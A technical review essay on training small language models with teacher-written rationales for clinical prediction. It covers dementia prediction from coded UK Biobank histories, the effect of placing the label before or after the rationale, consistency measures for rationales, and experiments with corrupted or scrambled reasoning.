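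The explanation for this result has changed. In June 2026, *Supervised Fine-tuning with Synthetic Rationale Data Hurts Real-World Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributed it to a conflict between telling a plausible story about a patient and distinguishing between patients. The October version, which has a new title, reports an experiment in which the same rationales did no harm when they came after the label, and limits the claim to training in which the rationale comes before the label.

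### Predicting dementia from coded histories

The data came from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The researchers selected 8,802 people who were later diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia, and 33,764 controls who were not. Each case had up to four controls, matched by sex and by age at the end of the record. The task was to predict whether a diagnosis would appear within five years. For the people who developed dementia, the researchers deleted everything from the year before the diagnosis so that the student models could not use the events leading up to it.

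The inputs are lists of coded events, not clinical notes. One man's record includes an alcohol-related disorder at age 58.4, epilepsy at 62.3, depression at 69.3, a low score on a reasoning test at 70.0 and disease of the brain's blood vessels at 73.1. There are 1,167 possible entries, but the average person has 17.7. Few entries are enough on their own to predict disease, so a student model has to combine weak signs that differ from person to person.

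The teacher, GPT-5.4, received each record with its correct label and had to explain the label using only evidence in the record. It wrote either a free paragraph of six to eight sentences or three short steps in which it picked out relevant events, weighed them and reached a conclusion. It was instructed not to output the label, but its conclusions revealed it. In the paragraph about this man, it concluded that his history makes a dementia code within five years "plausible".

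The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a newer model with more emphasis on reasoning. The researchers trained each model with every combination of three target formats (label-only and the two rationale formats), three training sizes and four learning rates, producing 72 students. They tested each student on the same 853 people with seven decoding settings, which control how a model picks its next token, giving 504 configurations. Judging by the published error counts, 189 of these people developed dementia.

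### The size of the harm

| Training | Mean ROC-AUC | Best ROC-AUC | Mean area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.504 |
| Free rationale, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 | 0.313 |
| Stepwise rationale, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 | 0.306 |

A random ranking would score 0.5 on ROC-AUC and about 0.22 on the last measure. The best rationale-trained configuration scored below the median label-only one, at 0.755, so better settings would probably not have closed the gap.

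The reported P-values for these differences are all below 10⁻⁴⁸, which overstates the certainty because the tests count seven decoding settings of a single student model as separate evidence, and every result depends on the same 853 people. But the differences are large enough to be convincing without them.

Decoding doesn't explain the gap either. Some sampling settings sharply lowered the scores of the label-only students, whose average fell from about 0.768 to 0.615 in the worst case. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the average across all students was 0.675. The two rationale formats must therefore have averaged about 0.63, or 0.14 below the label-only students. That gap is about the same as in the full comparison.

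More data mainly helped the label-only students. Their mean ROC-AUC rose from 0.707 with 1,533 training records to 0.725 with 3,831 and 0.771 with 15,323. Over the same range, students trained on free rationales gained 0.030, and those trained on stepwise rationales gained 0.005, which was not statistically significant. The gap widened with ten times as much data, which suggests that the rationale-trained students did not just need more practice at writing rationales. Even with the smallest training set, label-only students had a higher mean ROC-AUC than the best rationale-trained configuration of any size. Ross and colleagues also found that rationales could worsen robustness on general text when training sets were large.

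Qwen3-8B scored higher than Qwen2.5 when trained on labels alone (0.750 against 0.719), but lower when trained with free rationales (0.587 against 0.620) or stepwise ones (0.582 against 0.602).

### A smaller check on heart disease and stroke

The researchers repeated one comparison with cardiovascular disease as the outcome. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,533 records, once with labels alone and once with free rationales before the labels, and tested both versions on 853 people, 171 of whom developed the disease. ROC-AUC was 0.669 with labels alone and 0.632 with rationales.

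This is weak support for the dementia result. With 171 cases, each score has a standard error of about 0.024, so the difference could be chance. The label-only student ranked people slightly better, but the rationale-trained student had a higher F1 (0.181 against 0.056) and recall (12.3% against 2.9%). The rationale-trained student found 21 of the 171 cases and raised about 40 false alarms. The label-only student almost never predicted disease, finding five cases and raising fewer than five false alarms.

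### Were the rationales bad?

Poor rationales would be the simplest explanation for the harm. A clinical expert rated a sample of them for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record. The average ratings, presumably out of 10, ranged from 7.83 to 8.67 for rationales about men and from 7.00 to 8.00 for those about women. Every average is a multiple of one-sixth, allowing for rounding, which suggests that the expert rated only a handful of rationales.

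A rationale can also be rated highly without helping to separate the two groups, since a real risk factor such as high blood pressure can be common in both. A more relevant test would be to remove the conclusion from each rationale and have the expert guess the label from the remaining evidence.

### Rationales as worked examples

The researchers also prompted the original Qwen models, without fine-tuning, with five worked examples written by GPT-5.4, each containing a history, a rationale of the same style and a probability of dementia. Mean ROC-AUC was 0.552 without examples, 0.563 when the prompt only asked for reasoning, and 0.648 with the examples. The score with examples was higher than the average for students fine-tuned on rationales, but the label-only students did much better.

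When the prompt included the examples, Qwen3-8B's reasoning mentioned neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases, up from 13% when the prompt asked for reasoning but gave no examples. Mentions of cognitive tests rose from 70% to 99%.

Su and colleagues conclude that the rationales carry useful information, and that the harm comes from training a model to reproduce them. But they did not test the same five histories and probabilities without the rationales, so the examples might have helped without any explanation. Part of the gain could also come from a wider range of probabilities. Without examples, Qwen3-8B never gave a probability above 0.35 when it reasoned first, but with examples it gave probabilities as high as 0.85. A model that uses only a few low values gives many people the same score, and ROC-AUC counts each tie between a case and a control as half right.

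A study of a related task includes the missing control. In *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of 237 people describing a picture of a kitchen, about half of whom had a cognitive impairment. They gave small models worked examples containing a transcript and its label, with or without a rationale. The rationales came from the small model itself or from a larger teacher, GPT-4o or LLaMA 405B. The table shows F1 for the impaired group. For results with rationales, the validation column uses those from LLaMA 405B, and the test column uses those from whichever source did best.

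| Model | Validation, no rationales | Validation, rationales | Test, no rationales | Test, rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Rationales helped all three models on the 50 validation transcripts, which the researchers used to choose the number of examples. On the 71 test transcripts, they helped only LLaMA 8B. A later passage in the paper implies that this model scored below 0.76, not 0.78. On a second dataset, with 41 test participants, LLaMA 8B scored 0.74 without rationales and 0.75 with them.

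Fine-tuning on labels alone did better than any of these prompts on the first dataset, with an F1 of 0.83 for LLaMA 3B and 0.81 for LLaMA 8B. Taherinezhad and colleagues did not fine-tune any model to write rationales, so they could not compare the two uses directly. Their results still cast doubt on whether the rationales caused most of the improvement in the dementia prompts.

### Putting the label first

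The order experiment is better evidence that the rationales themselves did not cause the harm. Su and colleagues trained both models on the same free rationales, placed either before or after the label.

| Training | Qwen2.5, ROC-AUC | Qwen3, ROC-AUC | Qwen2.5, precision-recall area | Qwen3, precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.473 | 0.516 |
| Rationale-first | 0.738 | 0.676 | 0.390 | 0.404 |
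| Label-first | 0.814 | 0.788 | 0.567 | 0.505 |

Moving the label to the front raised ROC-AUC by 0.076 for Qwen2.5 and 0.112 for Qwen3. Both arrangements train the student on the same words, so the difference cannot come from medical errors in the rationales, the rationales' length, or the paragraph's many tokens outweighing the single label token.

Label-first training also scored higher than label-only training, by 0.032 and 0.017. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the gains are better evidence that performance recovered to the label-only level than that rationales helped.

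The experiment covers only dementia, and its results don't match the larger comparison. Qwen2.5 scored 0.738 with rationales first, but no rationale-trained configuration among the 504 scored above 0.698, so some other setting must have changed. The harm was also smaller than in the larger comparison, at 0.044 for Qwen2.5 and 0.095 for Qwen3.

### Why the order matters

A rationale-first student trains on rationales whose writer knew the label, but it has to write its own without knowing it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, propose a way to measure this mismatch. For a record X, a label y and a rationale of T tokens, it is

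D = (1/T) · Σ [H(r_t | X, r_1, …, r_(t−1)) − H(r_t | X, y, r_1, …, r_(t−1))]

with the sum running from t = 1 to T. H is entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token, so D is the average amount of uncertainty that seeing the label removes. Suppose a teacher is about to end a dementia rationale with either "plausible" or "unlikely". Without the label it gives each word a probability of 0.5, and with the label it gives one of them 0.95. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20. The student has to choose between those words from the record alone, and the prediction then follows the word it chose.

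Keeping the label out of the text doesn't remove the mismatch. When Peng and colleagues told a model not to reveal a known answer until the end, its reasoning shared fewer words with the answer, but D increased. They suggest that the model had to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Students scored up to 10 points higher when the model that wrote their training examples first outlined abstract steps and then filled in the outline. These experiments used general questions, not patient records. But the prompt for the dementia rationales also told the teacher to leave the label out, and that probably didn't make them resemble rationales written without access to the label.

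Other experiments confirm that a student's label depends heavily on the rationale when the rationale is written first. Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words of each rationale in the training data. For GPT-2 on commonsense questions, this cut accuracy from 67.2% to 34.6% when the rationale came before the label, but only from 70.9% to 69.6% when it came after. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 questions that a label-only student answered correctly and a rationale-first student got wrong. The rationale-first student had written a mistaken or irrelevant rationale for 75 of them and had repeated the question for 23. Its answer contradicted a sound rationale in only two.

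Zhu and colleagues also replaced the rationales with meaningless tokens of the same length, and accuracy returned to roughly the label-only level. The loss therefore came from the rationales' content, not from the number of tokens before the answer.

Writing a rationale before the prediction may also discard information about degrees of risk. Suppose a student model could estimate from the records that one person has a 30% risk of dementia and another a 10% risk. Neither is likely to develop dementia. If the student writes that conclusion for both, it will then give both a probability near zero, and the difference between them is lost. This can lower ROC-AUC, which measures how well the model ranks people by risk.

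The published error counts allow a rough check using balanced accuracy, which averages the percentages of cases and controls that a student classifies correctly. This measure uses only yes-or-no predictions. It was 8 points lower for the best free-rationale configuration than for the best label-only one (64% versus 72%), while ROC-AUC was 15 points lower on the same scale (0.698 versus 0.849). Lost detail about risk could therefore explain part of the harm, but students trained with rationales also made less accurate yes-or-no predictions. Averaging the predictions from many sampled rationales for each person might recover some of the lost detail.

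### Rationales written without the label

The order experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from the teacher seeing the label or from writing any rationale first. Training another group of students on rationales that the teacher wrote from the record alone would help separate these two causes.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that showing a teacher the answer damaged training on maths but not on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to disease prediction. They traced much of the harm to solutions that stated the answer early. In those solutions, deleting the line that first gave the answer raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%. Deleting the concluding sentence from the dementia rationales would be a similar and easy test.

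Zhu and colleagues had the teacher work out each answer itself and kept the rationales that reached the correct one. Rationale-first training still lowered accuracy on 11 of their 18 tasks, so it can do harm even when the teacher has not seen the label.

A clinical study using a similar procedure had better results. *MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026) trained student models to predict discharge diagnosis codes from what doctors knew when a patient arrived at hospital. Three teacher models wrote reasoning from admission notes. The researchers sampled 30 versions at a time and kept the best one if it agreed closely enough with a medical reference or the recorded diagnoses. They compared students trained on this reasoning with students trained on the same cases and codes without it.

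| Student | Macro F1, label-only | Macro F1, with reasoning | Micro F1, label-only | Micro F1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3 | 13.0 | 44.1 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.5 | 18.2 | 47.0 | 48.8 |

Macro F1 rose at every size, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Micro F1, which gives more weight to common codes, fell for the 8B student, although its results varied widely between training runs. Evidently, reasoning before the answer does not always harm clinical prediction, even with students about the size of those Su and colleagues used.

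It's unclear why the outcome was different. The median hospital admission has 12 codes, so working through the evidence may help more than it does with a single yes-or-no label. Only 37% of the coding attempts produced reasoning that passed the filter, and Frick and colleagues replaced the rest with label-only examples, so the students also practised giving codes directly. The test admissions came from the same hospital database as the training admissions, so the gains don't show whether the students relied less on shortcuts.

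### What the rationale-trained student got wrong

Su and colleagues compared the errors of the best label-only configuration with those of the best free-rationale one. The number of cases found can be calculated from the reported precision.

| | Label-only | Free rationale, then label |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 189 | 91 | 77 |
| False positives, of 664 controls | 26 | 86 |
| Precision | 77.8% | 47.2% |

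The label-only student predicted the outcome correctly for 85.5% of people, and the rationale-trained student for 76.8%. Predicting that nobody would develop dementia would have been correct for 77.8%.

To see which entries went with high scores, the researchers calculated how much higher the average score was for people with each entry than for people without it. For the label-only student, the biggest differences were for delirium (0.556), Parkinson's disease (0.510) and disease of the brain's blood vessels (0.485). Most people in the test set with these entries did develop dementia. The rationale-trained student also gave high scores to people with some of these conditions, but its top entries included disorders of the cornea and retina, scarring lung disease and duodenal ulcers. Su and colleagues interpret these as signs of general ill health. The differences are only associations, so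 a cornea disorder might rank highly because people who have one also tend to have other illnesses.

The label-only student correctly classified 119 people whom the other student misclassified. Of these, 77 were controls whom the other student marked as future cases, treating weak signs such as a high body mass index, smoking or abnormal blood fats as enough evidence. The remaining 42 were future cases whom it marked as healthy. One of these 42 had high blood pressure, diabetes, depression, anaemia and a very low result on a timed matching test, but the student discounted all of this because the record contained no dementia code.

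That last argument should not count as evidence, because the five dementia codes that define the outcome were absent from everyone's data. The researchers had cut off each case's history a year before the first of these codes, and no control had any of them.

### Is this shortcut reliance?

The student learned a worse rule when it put more weight on signs of general ill health, because relying on them caused errors even on a same-source test. A shortcut in the usual sense would have helped on that test. The records also contain codes instead of sentences, so a hospital's template or a nurse's habitual phrase could not act as a lexical shortcut.

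In rationale-first training, however, the text of the rationale becomes part of the evidence for the label. A teacher asked to explain why someone will stay healthy may mention the missing dementia code. Suppose it does so for 80% of controls and 10% of cases. About 97% of the training rationales with that remark would belong to controls, and the student could learn to predict "no dementia" whenever the remark appears. In use, the student writes the rationale itself. If it includes the remark equally often for cases and controls, only 79% of the people who receive it will be controls, the same share as in the whole dataset, so the remark no longer helps predict the label.

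This would be a lexical shortcut created by the rationales, and it would break when the student's own text replaced the teacher's. This explanation fits the 42 missed cases, but Su and colleagues did not count how often such remarks appeared in the training rationales for each label. They could also test it by deleting the remark from the student's rationale and checking whether the prediction changes.

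The experiment can't show whether the label-only students relied on shortcuts of their own. Their test records came from the same source as their training records, so habits in how British doctors record illnesses could have contributed to their better scores. Testing them on records from another health system would be a better check, as would adding an irrelevant code to patients' histories and counting how many predictions change.

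### The missing comparison with parallel targets

Su and colleagues did not train any students with parallel targets, the arrangement used in distilling step-by-step. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) compared it with the other arrangements in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*. They used Chinese-language tasks, such as detecting a writer's stance or sorting texts by topic, and gave the teacher the correct labels. The table shows average scores across five tasks.

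| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 73.39 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Rationale-first | 61.25 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Label-first | 68.09 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Parallel targets, one average loss | 70.47 | 86.98 | 90.99 |
| Parallel targets, separate losses | 77.03 | 88.81 | 91.78 |

Rationale-first training did worst at every size, as in the dementia study. But label-first training also did worse than label-only training, so putting the label first may not always prevent harm.

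The last two rows differ mainly in how the researchers calculated the loss. If a label has one token and its rationale has 100, a single average over all tokens gives the label about 1% of the weight. Averaging the label and rationale losses separately and then adding them gives each half the weight. Only students trained with separate losses consistently beat label-only students, and the gain shrank from 3.6 points for the smallest model to 0.4 for the largest.

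Practice at giving labels directly also mattered in *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring*. The best student, whose training included 2,400 examples with labels alone, scored 0.767. A student trained only on rationales scored 0.375, although it also had far fewer examples. Distilling step-by-step and the triage study by Hasan and colleagues both keep the label loss separate from the rationale loss, and rationales never did as much harm in the triage study as in the dementia study.

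## Whether the student learns the reasoning or only the style

The dementia student model trained on rationales wrote much like its teacher but weighed the evidence badly. A triage model could likewise write convincingly about a patient's sweating and arm symptoms while still basing its labels on the phrase "chest pain".

### A definition that experiments can test

A student has learned only the style if its rationales resemble the teacher's but its labels depend on features that the rationales don't cite. Researchers can establish the resemblance by comparing the texts, but they need an experiment to find out which features the labels depend on. They change the note and check whether the label changes too.

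Suppose a student labels the 58-year-old man's note an emergency and cites his arm and his sweating. Researchers could edit the findings in the note to point to muscle strain. If the student then writes "suggests muscle strain" but still predicts an emergency, only its rationale reflects the edited findings. Researchers could also reword "chest pain" in the original note without changing the findings. If the label changes but the rationale still cites the same findings, the label depended on the phrase.

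### Why text scores miss style imitation

Most studies evaluate rationales by their text. In the original triage study, Hasan and colleagues used BLEU, BERTScore and ratings by a language model. BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences in the student's rationale also appear in the teacher's. For two texts of equal length, the usual version is

BLEU = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where p_n is the share of the student's n-word sequences that match. Take the teacher's sentence "Chest pain that spreads to the arm, with sweating, suggests a heart attack and needs emergency assessment." If a student writes "without sweating" and copies the rest, it matches 16 of 17 words, 14 of 16 pairs, 12 of 15 triples and 10 of 14 four-word sequences. It scores 0.83 out of 1, although it has reversed a clinical finding. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it also gives credit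 for synonyms, but one wrong word in a long sentence may still cost little.

Better measures of a rationale's text would not show whether the student used that reasoning to choose its label. Two students could write identical rationales, and so get the same score on any text-only measure, while one chose its labels from the clinical findings and the other from a shortcut phrase. A language model that is also given the predicted label can detect when the rationale supports a different one, but it can't determine what produced the label.

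Ratings also depend on how researchers set up the judge. Qwen-3-8B gave the mid-sized Reason2Decide student 4.37 out of 5 in the original study and 4.79 in a follow-up. Both studies report the same macro F1 for the student, so they probably used the same trained models. The 0.42-point difference in ratings is larger than any gap between training methods that the follow-up measured with the same judge.

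### Recovering the label from the rationale

In the follow-up, *Reason2Decide-C*, Hasan, Babiker and colleagues (2026) tried to tie rationales more closely to predictions. They kept the original method's two training stages and made two changes to the second. The C stands for cycle consistency, meaning the student goes from note to label, from label to rationale, and from rationale back to label.

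One change concerns which label appears in the rationale prompt. The original method often inserted the student's own prediction, right or wrong. The new version uses the prediction mainly when the student is confident. The probability of using it is

p = f · σ(10(c − τ))

Here c is the student's confidence in its label, τ is its recent average confidence, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The factor f rises from 0 to 0.9 during training. Once f reaches 0.9, the probability is 0.45 for a prediction of average confidence, 0.79 if the confidence is 0.2 higher, and 0.11 if it is 0.2 lower. This rule doesn't help with confident mistakes, which a strong shortcut can easily cause.

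The other change is an added loss. After writing a rationale r̂ for the label ỹ in its prompt, the student receives the rationale without the note and has to give the label again:

L_cycle = −ln P(ỹ | r̂)

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_rationale + 0.1 · L_cycle

The cycle loss starts after the first 5% of the second stage. At each position, the researchers feed back a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, with weights that come from the student's probabilities and some random noise. They use a mixture because choosing a single word would prevent the loss from adjusting how the student writes. The student can lower the loss by writing rationales that reveal the label more clearly, or by getting better at reading them.

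Three measures use the same idea. If f(x) is the label the student predicts from the note, f(r̂) the label it predicts from its own rationale, f(r) the label it predicts from the reference rationale, and y the correct label, then

Consistency = share of cases where f(r̂) = f(x)

Sufficiency = share of cases where f(r̂) = y

Gold sufficiency = share of cases where f(r) = y

This consistency is unrelated to the measure of the same name in the breast cancer trial competition.

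### Large gains in consistency

The table shows results for T5-Base on the Alberta triage notes. The last column shows Qwen-3-32B's average rating, out of 5, of how well the rationale supports the predicted label.

| Training | Macro F1 | Consistency (%) | Sufficiency (%) | Gold sufficiency (%) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling step-by-step | 53.26 | 45.49 | 40.38 | 50.13 | 4.07 |
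| Reason2Decide | 59.92 | 45.28 | 37.59 | 46.61 | 4.34 |
| Reason2Decide-C | 60.25 | 86.26 | 59.38 | 82.86 | 4.48 |
| Without the cycle loss | 59.69 | 51.42 | 41.17 | 50.46 | 4.47 |
| Without the confidence rule | 59.75 | 79.01 | 57.44 | 81.53 | 4.35 |

Consistency nearly doubled, from 45.28% to 86.26%, while macro F1 rose by only 0.33 points, well within the uncertainty of the scores. This is unsurprising because the student still chooses its label before writing the rationale.

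The researchers also tested the method on three public datasets. One was PubMedQA, which they limited this time to yes-or-no questions. DDXPlus contains artificial patients with one of 49 diagnoses, and MedReason contains multiple-choice medical questions. These are the T5-Base results for Reason2Decide, followed by those for Reason2Decide-C:

| Dataset | Macro F1 | Consistency (%) | Sufficiency (%) | Gold sufficiency (%) |
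|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 89.67 → 89.80 | 64.78 → 96.42 | 64.03 → 87.71 | 67.14 → 83.04 |
| DDXPlus | 99.53 → 99.39 | 2.37 → 99.53 | 2.37 → 99.32 | 2.58 → 99.17 |
| MedReason | 18.86 → 18.88 | 0.05 → 24.58 | 0.00 → 8.58 | 0.00 → 0.31 |

The most striking result is on DDXPlus, where every fine-tuned student had a macro F1 above 99, but the earlier methods had a consistency of about 5% or less. Hasan and colleagues conclude that a student can perform a task almost perfectly while its rationales have little connection to its decisions.

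### Did the rationales improve, or the reading?

The gold sufficiency scores suggest instead that the Reason2Decide student's consistency is low because it cannot read rationales as input. On DDXPlus, it recovered the right diagnosis from only 2.58% of the reference rationales, about chance for 49 diagnoses, even though the teacher wrote those rationales with the diagnosis in its prompt and presumably named the disease in many of them. The student's low consistency is therefore almost no evidence about the rationales it writes.

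This failure isn't surprising, because the earlier students had only ever received notes, questions or lists of symptoms with the "predict" prefix, and the test gave them a paragraph of explanation instead. The paper defines gold sufficiency so that a low score reflects a limitation of the model rather than of the generated rationale, but it doesn't apply that reading when it discusses DDXPlus.

The same explanation fits most of the triage result. The original student's consistency (45.28%) was close to its gold sufficiency (46.61%), and both rose by roughly 40 points with the new method. If the student had mainly learned to write rationales that match its labels, it probably would not have become so much better at using the teacher's rationales.

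The ratings support this too. Qwen-3-32B judged whether each rationale supported the predicted label, so if the cycle loss greatly strengthened that support, removing it should have lowered the rating noticeably. Removing it cut consistency from 86.26% to 51.42%, but the rating only fell from 4.48 to 4.47. Removing the confidence rule lowered consistency less but the rating more.

The cycle loss also trains the student on nearly the same thing that the consistency score measures. It rewards the student for recovering the label in its prompt from its own rationale, and that label is often the student's own prediction. The test uses new notes, so the high scores reflect a skill that carries over to unseen patients. But the earlier students were not trained in this skill, so the comparison between methods is uneven.

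Some results suggest that the student's writing changed, though not necessarily for the better. On PubMedQA, the new T5-Base student recovered the correct answer from 87.71% of its own rationales but only 83.04% of the reference ones. On MedReason, the researchers had replaced exact mentions of the answer in the reference rationales with a placeholder. The student recovered the answer from 0.31% of those rationales but recovered its own prediction from 24.58% of the rationales it wrote, though the second figure varied widely between runs. The student's rationales evidently contain signs of the label that the reference rationales lack. These signs could be better evidence, stock phrases, or the answer itself copied from the prompt.

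A student could be perfectly consistent without giving any reasons. If it wrote "This patient needs the emergency department" whenever it predicted that label, it could recover the label from that sentence every time. In the invented example, a student that follows the phrase rule could write about a heart attack for every patient with chest pain and about a minor illness for everyone else. Its consistency would be 100% and its sufficiency 90% at the training site, although every label came from the phrase.

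*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) trained a model on label-conditioned rationales followed by labels, and its rationales and answers agreed about nine percentage points more than the original model's. The paper attributes this to the training rationales, which matched their labels because the teacher had seen the labels. Such training can teach a student to write rationales that match its answers, whether or not the rationales are right.

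Hasan and colleagues caution that their measures don't establish whether a rationale reflects the student's internal reasoning. They also warn of circularity, because Qwen-3-8B wrote the triage and DDXPlus rationales and the student may simply learn that model's style. Qwen-3-8B was also one of the two judges. The judging instructions add to this problem because they used triage category definitions that Qwen-3-32B had refined from sample notes and rationales. No clinician rated the students' rationales.

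A fairer comparison would be to train a separate model to predict labels from reference rationales, after removing any words that name the label, and then apply it to every student's rationales. This would show which students write more informative rationales. Testing whether the students' labels depend on the facts in those rationales would still require edited notes.

### Fluent steps with more errors

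Researchers noticed the gap between style and ability before most of these clinical studies. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained to imitate the outputs of commercial ones such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved the models' style and instruction following but did little for their factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers who compared their answers with ChatGPT's had trouble seeing this gap in ability.

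*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured both answer accuracy and reasoning quality in the same student model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked solutions to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two solutions for each of 10,178 questions. The researchers then split the student's reasoning into steps and used another language model, Kimi-K2.6, to check each step for factual errors while ignoring tone and fluency.

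| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer per question (%) | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| Accuracy, most common of 64 answers (%) | 74.7 | 84.1 |
| Steps with a factual error, Kimi-K2.6 (%) | 30.6 | 50.3 |
| Steps with a factual error, first clinical expert (%) | 22.8 | 35.8 |
| Steps with a factual error, second clinical expert (%) | 23.7 | 36.6 |

After training, the student gave better answers but made more false statements in its reasoning. In one case, it chose the right option both before and after training, but the trained version confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. Among the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of reasoning steps with errors rose from 22.1% to 37.5% after training. Keeping only rationales that lead to the right answer would therefore not remove the problem.

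Experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, which makes the finding more convincing than a result from one language model. The gap also remained when the researchers rewrote the steps to swap the two versions' tones. The size of the gap is less certain, because different judges gave different figures and a step counts as wrong if any claim in it is false.

The teacher's steps had an error rate of only 17.3%, so the student didn't simply inherit its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable student can copy the form of an expert explanation without knowing enough to support each claim, and that a short answer does little to correct those claims. Label-conditioned solutions made up only 4.3% of the training data, but leaving them out reduced the increase in errors by about a quarter.

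Not every student followed this pattern. The increase was smaller for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Mistral-7B, which started with much lower accuracy and more errors, wrote better steps after training. It seems to have learned an ability it lacked from its teacher's solutions, not only their style.

Because the study compared each student with its original version and not with one trained on answers alone, it can't show whether the written reasoning caused the better answers. It also measured whether the steps were true, but not whether the answers depended on them. A student could use a shortcut and still describe the medicine correctly, or use a true fact to reach its answer and then explain it badly.

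Checking steps seem particularly easy to imitate. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained models on solutions to cryptarithms, puzzles in which each letter stands for a digit. A base model could already do the column arithmetic correctly 97% to 100% of the time, but could not search the possible assignments of digits to letters. After training, the students wrote steps that looked like checks, but their verdicts didn't follow from the evidence. The puzzles are unlike triage, but a clinical student model could similarly learn to write "no signs of infection" without checking the note for fever.

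Students also copy the length of their training examples closely. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) trained students on maths solutions after removing up to 30% of the tokens. Students trained on full solutions wrote 189 tokens on average, while those trained on the shortest wrote 134, about 29% fewer. The length of a student's rationale therefore reflects its training text more than the amount of reasoning the case needs.

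### Training on damaged reasoning

Researchers can deliberately corrupt the teacher's rationales and measure how much accuracy the student loses. If false or scrambled rationales work almost as well as sound ones, the student is probably not benefiting from their reasoning.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long maths solutions written by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, after damaging either the solutions' content or their structure. The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests.

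| Training solutions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, with the final write-up kept | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Wrong answers and many wrong digits lowered scores only slightly, while reordering steps or leaving some out removed the whole gain. The small differences are uncertain, since most of the 3.2-point loss from wrong answers comes from three problems on a 30-problem exam. The loss from disrupting the steps is too large to be explained by a few problems.

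When trained on solutions with 67% of the steps deleted, the student used words such as "wait" and "but" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much. Its accuracy was 53.5%, below the original model's 56.7%, so it had copied the style of reasoning without the benefits. Removing all words of this kind from otherwise intact solutions left accuracy at 63.0%.

Factual accuracy can still matter, even though the 32-billion-parameter student tolerated wrong digits. That student could already do arithmetic, so it could learn when to check or restart a calculation and then supply the numbers itself. A T5 model with 250 million parameters probably has much less medical knowledge. If its training rationales contain false claims about heart attacks, it may have no other source of correct information.

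Wadhwa and colleagues found a different pattern with smaller students and everyday questions. In all nine combinations of student and dataset, not just those with GPT-2, shuffling the words of the rationales reduced accuracy by 25 to 54 points when the rationale came before the label, but by no more than 3 points when it came after.

Hiding words at random had similar effects. Hiding about 20% made little difference in either order. With 60% hidden, rationale-first students did worse than students trained without rationales. Label-first students still benefited from the rationales at that level, and their accuracy fell to that of label-only training only when researchers hid more words.

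Wadhwa and colleagues also asked people to choose up to 15 words in each rationale that they thought were needed to answer the question. Training on these words helped less than training on words chosen by their measured influence on a model's answer. On the one dataset where the researchers compared both, the human-chosen words produced about two-thirds as much gain with GPT-2 and about a quarter as much with the other two students.

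*Beyond Semantics* (2025) goes further, arguing that the steps a model writes can raise accuracy without meaning what they appear to mean, and that forcing them to make sense is unnecessary for performance and could mislead readers. The shuffled maths solutions are some evidence that this does not hold everywhere, because the logical order of the steps clearly mattered there. The claim is more plausible for label-first students, which can gain from a rationale even when its words are in random order.

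### What a gain from incoherent rationales means

If a student gains as much from scrambled rationales as from coherent ones, its higher accuracy doesn't show that it learned to reason from the evidence to the label. The gain needn't come from style either, because scrambling removes most of it. The words alone may still help the student identify useful findings.

The mismatched rationales in the shortcut experiments by Ross and colleagues suggest that the words still have to belong to the right example. Wadhwa and colleagues scrambled the words within each rationale but kept each rationale with its own question.

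Learning from word lists is a particular problem in medicine because the lists don't show which symptoms are negated. "Chest pain without sweating after lifting" and "sweating without chest pain after lifting" contain the same words but describe different patients. A student that learned only from the words could associate "sweating" with emergencies, even in notes where the patient is not sweating.

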